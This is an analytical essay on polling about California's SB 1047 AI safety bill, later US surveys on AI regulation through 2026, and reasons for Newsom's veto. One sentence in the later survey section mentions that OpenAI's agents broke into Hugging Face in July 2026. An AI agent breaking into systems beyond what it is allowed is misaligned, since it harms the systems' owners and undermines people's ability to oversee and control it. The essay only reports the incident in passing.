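In early August, AIPI polled Californians on changes Anthropic wanted made to the bill. Seventeen percent agreed that the state should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Respondents favored keeping the Frontier Model Division by 56 to 16 percent. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without tech companies' changes.

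Wiener then made several of those changes, and AIPI's next poll found 70 percent support, slightly more than before. Support should have fallen after the Frontier Model Division was removed if voters had cared about it, but they probably never heard about the removal. In late August, AIPI described the bill with the same sentence it had used in July, though the bill had changed a good deal since then.

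The September poll addressed the complaint that AIPI wrote questions to favor its own position. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander calls it an "adversarial collaboration", a test designed jointly by people who disagree. The question listed safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and civil lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included opponents' fear that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favor.

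This is the best evidence of how voters reacted to a short description that both sides could accept, but it doesn't test the strongest possible campaign against the bill. The argument about open-source AI mattered a great deal to Ball and to people who build software, but most voters have probably never thought about it. The first question didn't mention companies or jobs leaving California. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs worked best for campaigners who wanted more regulation, and opponents could presumably use the subject too.

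### How firm were the opinions?

In July, respondents backed the bill by 59 to 20 percent, but only 52 percent of the same respondents said Newsom should sign it. When asked how their own legislators should vote, 47 percent wanted them to vote for it, 15 percent wanted them to vote against it, and 38 percent were unsure. Support was 12 points lower on this question than on the bill itself, but opposition was lower too, because people had mostly moved to "not sure".

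That makes sense if many of the original answers meant "this sounds good". People can easily say that about a paragraph on a screen, but telling a legislator how to vote requires more confidence, which many people reasonably lacked.

The answers also depended on whether AIPI let people say they were unsure. In the July poll, more than a third of the sample didn't know whether the legislature should pass the bill. But when the poll asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, nearly everyone picked one of the three. The published results show no "not sure" option for that question.

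In YouGov's September poll, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no third choice, and 80 percent chose signing and 20 percent chose rejection. Economic Security Project Action put the 80 percent figure in its headline. But opposition was eight points higher than on the first question and support only two points higher, so most of the undecided seem to have leaned toward rejection when they had to choose.

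In the joint poll, AIPI and Ball followed the first question with a longer set of arguments and asked which side people agreed with. Then they named some of the people and groups on each side. The supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times and the service employees' union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors.

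| Question in the joint poll | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 54% | 61% | 46% |
| Agree more with supporters after hearing who they are | 48% | 50% | 47% |

By the last question, 33 percent sided with the critics and 19 percent were unsure. The bill's lead had fallen from 37 points to 15.

The names may explain part of this. Between the first question and the last, supporters lost 18 points among Democrats but only six among Republicans, which is roughly what we'd expect if some Democrats followed Pelosi or were put off by Musk. But in the last question, pollsters also repeated the opponents' arguments about vague rules and burdens on startups, and asked whom people agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill. Only a survey experiment that gave the names to one group and not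 another could separate these effects.

A voter who followed the news in September would have heard about Pelosi and Musk as well as the arguments. For that voter, the 48 to 33 result may be a better guide than the 62 to 25 result. It also suggests how real publicity might have affected opinion.

People's answers about how they would vote were just as sensitive to wording. The Latino Community Foundation reported that eight in ten Latino voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make sure it was "safe, secure, and trustworthy". In July, AIPI asked whether a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect people's votes, and offered "it wouldn't make a difference" as an answer. In the breakdown the Future of Life Institute published, only 38 percent of Latino respondents said they would be more likely to vote for that representative. The figure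 was the same for the whole sample, 47 percent of whom said it would make no difference.

### What a margin of 5.2 points means

AIPI interviewed 1,000 people in July and reported a margin of error of 5.2 points. The usual figure for a poll of that size is 3.1. It comes from the formula for a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of being chosen. At the standard 95 percent confidence level, and for a result near 50 percent, the margin is

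1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

AIPI's margin of error was larger because it had to weight respondents' answers. For example, if an online panel has too few people without college degrees, the pollster can count each of their answers more heavily. This makes the sample look more like the state, but it also makes the result less precise because it depends more on a small number of people.

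We can work backward from the reported margin to find the *effective sample size*, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same precision:

0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.052)² ≈ 355.

So AIPI's 1,000 interviews were about as informative as 355 interviews with randomly chosen Californians. The same calculation works for other polls. For comparison, the table includes *Californians and Their Government* (2024), a September survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), an established pollster in the state.

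| Poll | People interviewed | Margin from the simple formula | Reported margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 355 |
| AIPI, early August | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 400 |
| AIPI with Ball | 1,018 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 784 |
| PPIC, likely voters | 1,071 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 702 |
| YouGov | 1,136 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 999 |

AIPI's first two samples needed a lot of correction, and its September sample needed much less. The Chamber's reported margin of 3.09 points doesn't show that its poll was more precise than AIPI's, because that is exactly what the simple formula gives for 1,005 people, with no allowance for weighting. The margins that David Binder Research, USC and the Latino Community Foundation reported also match the simple formula. At least the last two weighted their data, so their true margins were probably somewhat larger. AIPI's polls look less precise partly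 because AIPI was more open about the effect of weighting.

The July lead of 39 points was far too large for any of this to put it in doubt. The margins of error matter more when people compare polls. Lovely wrote in the Guardian (*Californians want controls on AI*, 2024) that six statewide polls with arguments on both sides had shown strong majority support, which rose over time. The clearest rise is in AIPI's own series, from 59 percent to 65 and then 70. The first increase, of six points, is within the combined margin of error of about seven points. The total increase of 11 points is larger than chance would usually produce, so some of it may be real.

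But the share of people who were neither for nor against the bill also fell, from 22 percent in July to 10 percent in early August, and opposition rose by five points. That looks more like an increase in people choosing a side than like persuasion. Publicity or a change in who took the survey could explain it. The joint poll in September, which used a different question, found 62 percent support.

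Precision matters even more for small groups. AIPI's July press release, *New Poll*, put tech workers in its headline because 64 percent of them supported the bill, compared with 59 percent of all respondents. Wiener's office later said in a press release on the California State Senate website that tech workers were "even more likely" than the general public to support it.

The breakdown doesn't include the number of tech workers polled, but we can estimate it. Seventy-one percent of tech workers supported the Frontier Model Division, compared with 51 percent of everyone else and 53 percent overall, so tech workers must have made up about a tenth of the weighted sample. A tenth of an effective sample of 355 is about 35 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so a lead of five or six points is well within the margin of error. When AIPI asked how legislators should vote,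 46 percent of tech workers were in favor, compared with 47 percent of other people. The poll suggests that tech workers were not strongly against the bill, even though their employers loudly opposed it, but it can't show that they liked it more than other Californians did.

The same press release says that 73 percent supported testing models for catastrophic capabilities. But in the full results, 67 percent supported testing and 73 percent supported the shutdown requirement.

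YouGov warns that its margin of error doesn't account for bias in who joins its panel, and PPIC says question wording, question order and timing can also affect results. In polls on SB 1047, wording affected the results far more than sampling did.

### State or federal?

Each side could cite a poll to say that voters agreed with it about which level of government should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent of likely voters thought AI policy was "best addressed" at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the joint poll a month later, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

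The two results are compatible. The Chamber's poll was about an ideal arrangement, and the joint poll was about what California should do while Congress was failing to act. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law, so he could have honestly chosen the federal answer in the Chamber's poll and the state answer in the joint poll. Many voters may have thought the same.

AIPI asked a different question in its July poll, and 57 percent wanted California to lead while 16 percent did not. The alternative offered was to avoid "harsh regulations", so people who wanted strict federal rules but no state ones had no suitable answer.

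None of these questions let people choose both levels of government. A national poll the following year did, and 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. The ban was a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, opposed it. Even so, the result makes it likely that many Californians who chose one level would have accepted both.

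### How much support was there?

Lovely acknowledged in the Guardian that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted the polls he cited, and that opponents dismissed them for that reason. He did not mention the USC poll, which would have been his best answer. It had the largest sample and came from academics who were mainly asking about the presidential race and other contests. They found 56.9 percent in favor and 14.7 percent against, while 28 percent took neither side. They published the result on September 30, the day after Newsom vetoed the bill.

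USC's press release describes the bill favorably, as a requirement for developers to adopt "safety measures", and doesn't give the full question. Even so, the result is close to those of the polls that presented arguments from both sides. Together, the polls suggest that 55 to 70 percent of California voters would have supported the bill given a short, reasonably fair description, and 15 to 25 percent would have opposed it. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored the bill than opposed it.

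I would not lean on these numbers for anything more specific.

The polls cannot show that voters rejected Anthropic's amendments or preferred a particular standard of liability, because hardly anyone could have had a view on such details before a pollster raised them. They support the opponents' case even less, since the only poll that found more opposition than support did not include an explanation of the bill's purpose.

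The polls also don't show that many voters cared much about the issue. AIPI itself wrote that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Voters in the Latino Community Foundation's poll backed SB 1047 by a wide margin, but when asked about the top issues facing the country, they named the cost of living, housing and jobs.

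## What surveys found about AI regulation from 2024 to 2026

Groups that had taken a side on SB 1047 paid for most of the polls about it. Universities, news organizations and nonpartisan research centers, which had no stake in the bill, ran surveys about AI in general. Headlines about these surveys often conflate worry about AI, support for more regulation, and support for a particular rule or regulator. Someone can be worried and want more regulation without knowing which rule would help.

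### Opinion in August 2024

The best baseline is the survey of 5,410 American adults described in Pew Research Center's *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence*. It ran from August 12 to 18, 2024, the week in which Wiener amended SB 1047. Pew is nonpartisan and recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which usually gives a better cross-section of the country than an online panel that people choose to join.

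*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 51 percent of those adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 11 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to roughly half by August 2023. Wiener published his first outline of SB 1047 a month later, so the fight over the bill can't have caused that rise.

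Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 58 percent of respondents overall said "not far enough" and 21 percent said "too far". Among Democrats, 64 percent worried more about too little regulation, as did 55 percent of Republicans.

Sixty-two percent of the same people had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent felt the same about companies developing and using AI responsibly. Joe Biden was president at the time, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the government (70 percent to 54 percent). A poll ahead of the 2026 midterms, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in federal regulation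 of AI, but 57 percent of "MAGA supporters" were confident in it. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but confidence in federal regulation probably depends partly on who is president.

### California in 2025

Just over half of Californians had a negative view of AI in a PPIC survey that Jefferson Public Radio reported three months after the veto (*Just over half of Californians have negative views of AI*, 2024).

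*California AI Compass* reports a more detailed survey of 1,400 Californians, which Diffusion conducted with TechEquity Collaborative between April 29 and May 8, 2025. The sample had a core of 1,000 people, plus extra interviews with Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and tech-savvy adults. The survey didn't ask about SB 1047. TechEquity, which campaigns on technology's economic effects, isn't neutral on regulation, and the report advises lawmakers and campaigners on which groups they can win over.

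Fifty-five percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about the future of AI, and 33 percent were more excited. Seventy percent agreed that the state needed "strong laws" to force companies to make AI safe and secure because voluntary guidelines were not enough, while 18 percent preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference. Respondents were also nine points more likely to trust the state government than the federal government to control AI.

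The 70 percent figure is good evidence that Californians didn't want companies to regulate themselves. But someone who opposed SB 1047 could easily have chosen "strong laws" too, since few of the bill's opponents wanted AI to go unregulated.

Diffusion also asked which risks people thought were likely and worrying. Fake photographs and videos, loss of privacy and disinformation ranked highest. Existential risks, autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons also worried people but seemed more distant to them. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. Californians could therefore want strong laws for reasons that had little to do with the harms SB 1047 addressed.

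### What repeated questions show

Gallup and the Quinnipiac University Poll have tracked changes in opinion by repeating the same questions. Gallup has done so every year since 2023 with Bentley University, and its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results. Quinnipiac has asked since April 2025 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the latest results, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers the earlier ones.

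Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best series of polls on support for regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages, so it has political aims, but its wording could create a false trend only if the wording changed between polls.

| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
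|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
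| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September | 21% in October 2026 |

Answers to Gallup's first question turned sharply against AI between 2025 and 2026, but this only returned them to about their 2023 level. Trust in business followed a similar path. Bentley University-Gallup's *Business in Society Report 2024* (2024) found that 77 percent of Americans did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Trust fell in 2026 but was still slightly higher than in 2024.

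Young adults are the exception. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

The six-point rise in Navigator's polling is modest but probably real. Sampling error alone would usually make two polls of 1,000 people each differ by no more than about four points. The rise also fits the direction of the other 2026 results.

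Quinnipiac found about as many people expecting AI to harm their daily lives in September 2026 as in March, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and executives of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown by September. But the share who wanted politicians to make AI a priority nearly doubled between August and October. Perhaps the incidents convinced people already worried about AI that the government should deal with it now. However, a question about daily life may miss new fears about hacking or human survival, and the midterm campaign was under way, so these polls can't isolate the effect of the incidents.

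Surveys from 2024 and 2026 asked different questions about AI regulation, so their results don't form a reliable trend. In 2024, Pew asked Americans which of two possible mistakes in future regulation worried them more, and 58 percent said not going far enough. In October 2026, under a different president, the University of Southern California asked about what the government was doing at the time, and 76 percent said it was doing too little to regulate AI. RealClearPolling described Pew's 58 percent as people who thought the government had "not gone far enough", which would imply that support rose by 18 points in two years. Some of the 18 points may be a real change in opinion, but we can't tell how many.

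### Democrats and Republicans in late 2026

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that majorities in every region, age group and party think the government does too little to regulate AI. The findings come from the USC survey of 2,980 people, which the researchers ran for a podcast about AI and data centers.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results by party. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about how fast AI is developing for The Economist at the end of May.

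| Survey in 2026 | View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 24–28 | AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (USC), October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |

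Every figure in the table is a majority, which is unusual for a question about regulating an American industry. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey also found that majorities across party lines thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Republicans are consistently less keen on regulation than Democrats, but they do not appear enthusiastic about AI in any of these results.

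The two questions about speed gave almost the same overall result, but the gap between the parties was five points in YouGov's poll and 22 in AP-NORC's. The different wording and panels may explain this, but President Trump had also spoken out against slowing AI down, citing competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If some Republicans followed him and some Democrats reacted against him, the parties could have moved apart without changing the total. The next YouGov poll with the same question would test this better than the AP-NORC poll does.

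Quinnipiac's September questions were closer to the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Would people endorse any regulation?

Some evidence supports the objection that people endorse the regulation of almost anything when a pollster asks. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), by researchers from MIT and a program that trains AI safety researchers, surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposed AI rules. Majorities supported 17 of them, but respondents didn't have to choose between the rules, so they could approve of every one that sounded good.

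Questions about pausing AI development show the same problem. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two pause questions were worded differently, but at least part of the gap surely exists because Quinnipiac offered a milder alternative. Many people who say yes to a pause seem to mean that they want more caution.

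Support holds up much better when a question mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This is limited evidence that people would accept a drawback, because 77 percent of people in the same poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and for them a slowdown was a benefit.

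Competition with China is a better test, because few Americans want China to win. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. The majority was large even though both options were worded attractively.

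People also rated some goals above others, though they could have endorsed them all. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The lower rating for innovation suggests that respondents weren't simply agreeing with whatever sounded good.

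None of these questions measured whether people would support regulation if they had to give up something themselves, such as a tool they use at work. The closest evidence is the opinion of frequent AI users, since strict rules would affect them most. In Navigator's poll, 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66 percent of all respondents. In the USC survey, 73 percent of daily users thought the government did too little. These users may not have considered that regulation could make chatbots slower or more expensive.

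The skeptic is therefore right to doubt the exact percentages, especially when a pollster describes a single proposal favorably. Diffusion found that support for privacy protections in California rose from 81 to 86 percent after respondents received more information, and concluded that support was "not a product of ignorance". But it called that information "messaging", and the sponsors of SB 1047 had also raised support by telling people more about what they liked. The evidence that people prefer caution to speed is stronger, because they keep choosing caution when they have to give up speed to get it.

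### Which rules, and which regulator?

The best evidence on particular kinds of regulation comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They first asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was strong in all seven countries, and the US level was among the highest.

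Respondents then compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal combined three features:

- its goal was either innovation or safety;
- either the government or technology companies would be in charge;
- the rules would be either national or international.

In this *conjoint experiment*, people chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Because the combinations of features vary, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's chance of being chosen.

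Safety mattered most. Proposals aimed at safety won about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time compared with 44. The 56 percent isn't directly comparable to Fox's eight in ten because the two numbers measure different things. Even when both proposals in a pair aimed at safety, one had to lose, and such pairs pull the averages toward 50 percent.

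The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred government authority to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In the workplace, respondents across the seven countries did not clearly prefer the government to companies. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the scale's midpoint, which supports the skeptic's view that people tend to like regulation of any kind. But the forced choices still show which features people prefer.

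Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American AI policy, which emphasizes innovation and lets the market lead, doesn't match what Americans want. Their data support this for safety and government authority. But the experiment doesn't show that Americans would prefer a law like SB 1047, because it did not cover frontier models, audits or liability, and "safety" in policing could mean protection from wrongful arrest.

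Surveys are less consistent on who should regulate AI. According to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74 percent of voters in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. Navigator let people choose up to three regulators they trusted from a list. Only 33 percent picked a new federal agency for AI, while 48 percent picked independent experts from outside government and the industry. AI companies and an international organization got 21 percent each, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

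The two results are compatible, because a voter can approve of a bipartisan agency when it is the only regulator offered but trust independent experts more. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the three most popular choices to decide how advanced AI develops, ahead of the technology companies building it. People seem to want experts who answer to neither politicians nor companies. That is difficult to arrange because someone has to appoint the experts and enforce their decisions.

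Distrust of government may also weaken support for strict rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in the government were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and general support for regulation. These findings are compatible if people can agree that AI "requires regulation" without trusting any particular regulator, but want to trust the government before it bans something. Both studies found that people who saw AI as riskier wanted more regulation.

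### Polls on barring states from regulating AI

After the veto, opponents of state AI laws turned to preemption, the use of federal law or policy to override or forbid state laws. Polls on preemption have the same weakness as those on SB 1047, because groups campaigning against preemption paid for several of them.

In May 2025 Common Sense Media, which was fighting a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, surveyed 1,022 voters with the polling firm Echelon Insights. Fifty-nine percent opposed putting the ban in a federal budget bill. Republicans opposed this by 50 to 31 percent, although the Republican-led House had just passed the bill containing it.

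In the same survey, 81 percent of respondents, including 78 percent of Republicans, agreed that AI advances were "exciting but also bring risks" and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement combines an uncontroversial remark about AI with a loaded description of the ban, so the 59 percent figure is a much better measure of opposition.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported polls in the districts of two members of Congress who had proposed a preemption bill. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, opposed the bill. In Republican Jay Obernolte's California district, 56 percent of 866 likely voters opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic risk from AI. In Democrat Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district, 63 percent of 637 likely voters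 opposed weakening such laws.

These are among the few polls on preemption that mention catastrophic risk. Voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening those laws almost as strongly as they opposed weakening California's chatbot laws, which 58 percent did not want weakened. But Obernolte would have described his bill as creating one national standard, and if the pollster told people that it would "weaken" protection against catastrophe, that wording produced some of the opposition.

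DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* presents the choice between state and national rules most fairly. Forty-two percent of Californians wanted the state to lead on AI regulation even if its rules diverged from federal standards, 38 percent wanted national rules to avoid a patchwork, and 20 percent were unsure. State leadership had more support in AIPI's 2024 poll with Dean Ball, which asked what California should do if Congress did nothing. Opposition to preemption therefore seems strongest when people expect it to leave AI unregulated, since Californians divide almost evenly when national rules are the alternative.

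### How AI ranks against other issues

Most Americans now want more regulation of AI, but few put it near the top of their concerns. In Navigator's October 2026 poll, people could choose five issues as priorities, and 21 percent chose AI, about the same share as chose crime or taxes. AI's share had grown more than any other issue's that year. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 61 percent, jobs and the economy by 44 percent, and healthcare by 41 percent.

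AI ranked even lower in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, coming last of 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organization launched by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores had lost a race for Congress in New York in which he was a leading target of the AI industry. Because his organization had good reason to publicize a higher ranking, this is one of the more believable results from an interested sponsor.

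Californians in 2025 had similar priorities. When Diffusion asked which issue they most wanted elected leaders to prioritize, 31 percent chose inflation and rising prices, 18 percent jobs and the economy, 13 percent threats to democracy, and 9 percent housing affordability.

Lists like these probably understate how much AI matters to voters, because they treat AI and jobs as separate issues. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that losing jobs, including his own, was his greatest concern about AI. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. If he were given Navigator's list, he could reasonably choose "jobs and the economy", and the poll would not count him as someone who cared about AI.

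Even voters who care about AI have no obvious party to vote for on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

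## Why majority support did not prevent the veto, and what followed

Most voters approved of SB 1047 when a pollster described it fairly, but Newsom vetoed it anyway. His veto message accepted a good deal of the supporters' case and rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", and wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

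### What Newsom said was wrong with the bill

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would hold large models to strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing guidance.

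The first objection implies that the bill was too narrow and the second that it was too strict, but they are consistent if the state should regulate uses of AI instead of models, as Andrew Ng had argued. A law on uses could cover a small program that screens job applicants without covering a large one when it is used to write birthday poems.

Scott Alexander didn't believe the first objection. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would spare small developers, that supporters had gladly given them, and that "zero" people wanted a veto because the bill was too easy on small models. He also considered the more generous reading, that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI. He argued that if terrorists adapted one of Meta's models to make a weapon, a law on uses would have to bind the terrorists, who would presumably ignore it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued similarly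 on his blog, thezvi, that once a company has released an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what people do with it.

This is a good reply for weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't answer the worry about small models. A small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a virus more than a huge chatbot would, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But that is a reason to pass a second law. Without either law, AI companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Wiener wrote in a post that Legal Dive quoted. He told KQED that the bill dealt with harms "people are trying to perpetrate today".

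### Fear for the economy

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned California's leading AI companies before any flaw in the bill, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". A governor could worry about driving companies away without expecting many to leave, because losing even one or two would be embarrassing and expensive.

Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that several researchers at leading AI companies scoffed at the idea that the bill would change where or how their employers did business. One called talk of an exodus "bullshit". These researchers knew the companies from the inside, but researchers don't usually decide where a company puts its offices. Newsom had also heard the opposite from founders and investors, who do make those decisions.

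### Donors, lobbyists and fellow Democrats

The bill's supporters favored the explanation that Newsom vetoed it to help rich friends. Alexander, relying partly on anonymous sources, points to Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. In 2021 Conway helped organize the tech industry against the attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the anti-recall campaign. Alexander writes that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill" but admits he doesn't fully understand why. He suspects something similar of Garry Tan of Y Combinator and the investor Reid Hoffman.

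Newsom plausibly took Conway's calls, but some of the Hollywood figures who wanted him to sign had also campaigned against the recall, and one of them, J.J. Abrams, had given Newsom money. He was going to disappoint some of his backers whatever he did, so we can't infer his decision from the favors he owed. Conway's much larger contribution and ties to other donors may have mattered more.

The opponents also hired people Newsom knew. Lovely, citing Fast Company, writes that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby the governor for a veto. Newsom had notoriously broken his own state's COVID rules by attending Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. This is good evidence that the opponents thought access to the governor was worth paying for. Nobody has published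 what the lobbyists told him or shown whether he would have signed the bill without them.

Lovely also examined the Democrats in Congress who had urged a veto. Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna all represented parts of Silicon Valley. He added up what each of them had received from their 20 largest contributors over their careers, counting donations from the contributors' employees. By his calculation:

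- AI companies and AI investors had given the three more than $2.7 million;
- software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million;
- together this was nearly half of the money from their top 20 contributors;
- Google was the largest single source, at nearly $1 million.

For Nancy Pelosi, he used her financial disclosure for 2023, which put the household's shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at between $16 million and $80 million. Her husband bought about $2.4 million more of Nvidia in June and July 2024.

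These figures show that the bill's critics had financial ties to the industry, but not that the ties caused the criticism. Career totals include donations made long before SB 1047 was introduced. Google's employees live in or near these districts, and many would give to their local Democrat regardless of the bill. "Nearly half" is a share of the money from the top 20 contributors, not of everything the three had raised. To learn whether donations changed anyone's position, we'd have to compare these members with others who had similar donors but stayed quiet or supported the bill. A state safety law would probably have had little effect on the value of Pelosi's Nvidia shares.

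More importantly, Lovely made no such calculation for Newsom, who made the decision. Lofgren and Pelosi could at most make a veto easier to defend. A Democratic governor rejecting a Democratic legislature's bill could say that the former Speaker of the House and the senior Democrat on the House science committee had told him to.

### Why a veto was cheap

Majority support would have carried more weight if voters had cared more about the bill. Newsom was in his second and final term, so Californians could not vote him out as governor, and few would have rejected him for another office over SB 1047. The people who cared most were investors, founders, AI researchers, union leaders and actors, and they were far more divided than the poll respondents.

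Because the bill had low salience, Newsom risked little with most voters whether he signed or vetoed it, so public opinion doesn't explain his choice. He may have vetoed it for his stated reasons, out of concern for the economy, or under pressure from people he knew. These motives are hard to separate because donors and lobbyists were making the economic argument to him. What he signed later is better evidence of his motive than anything he or his critics said in 2024.

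### The expert group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom had promised that experts would help him find a better approach. Alexander compared this to O.J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. Alexander was especially suspicious because the first expert named was Fei-Fei Li, whose op-ed had greatly helped the bill's opponents.

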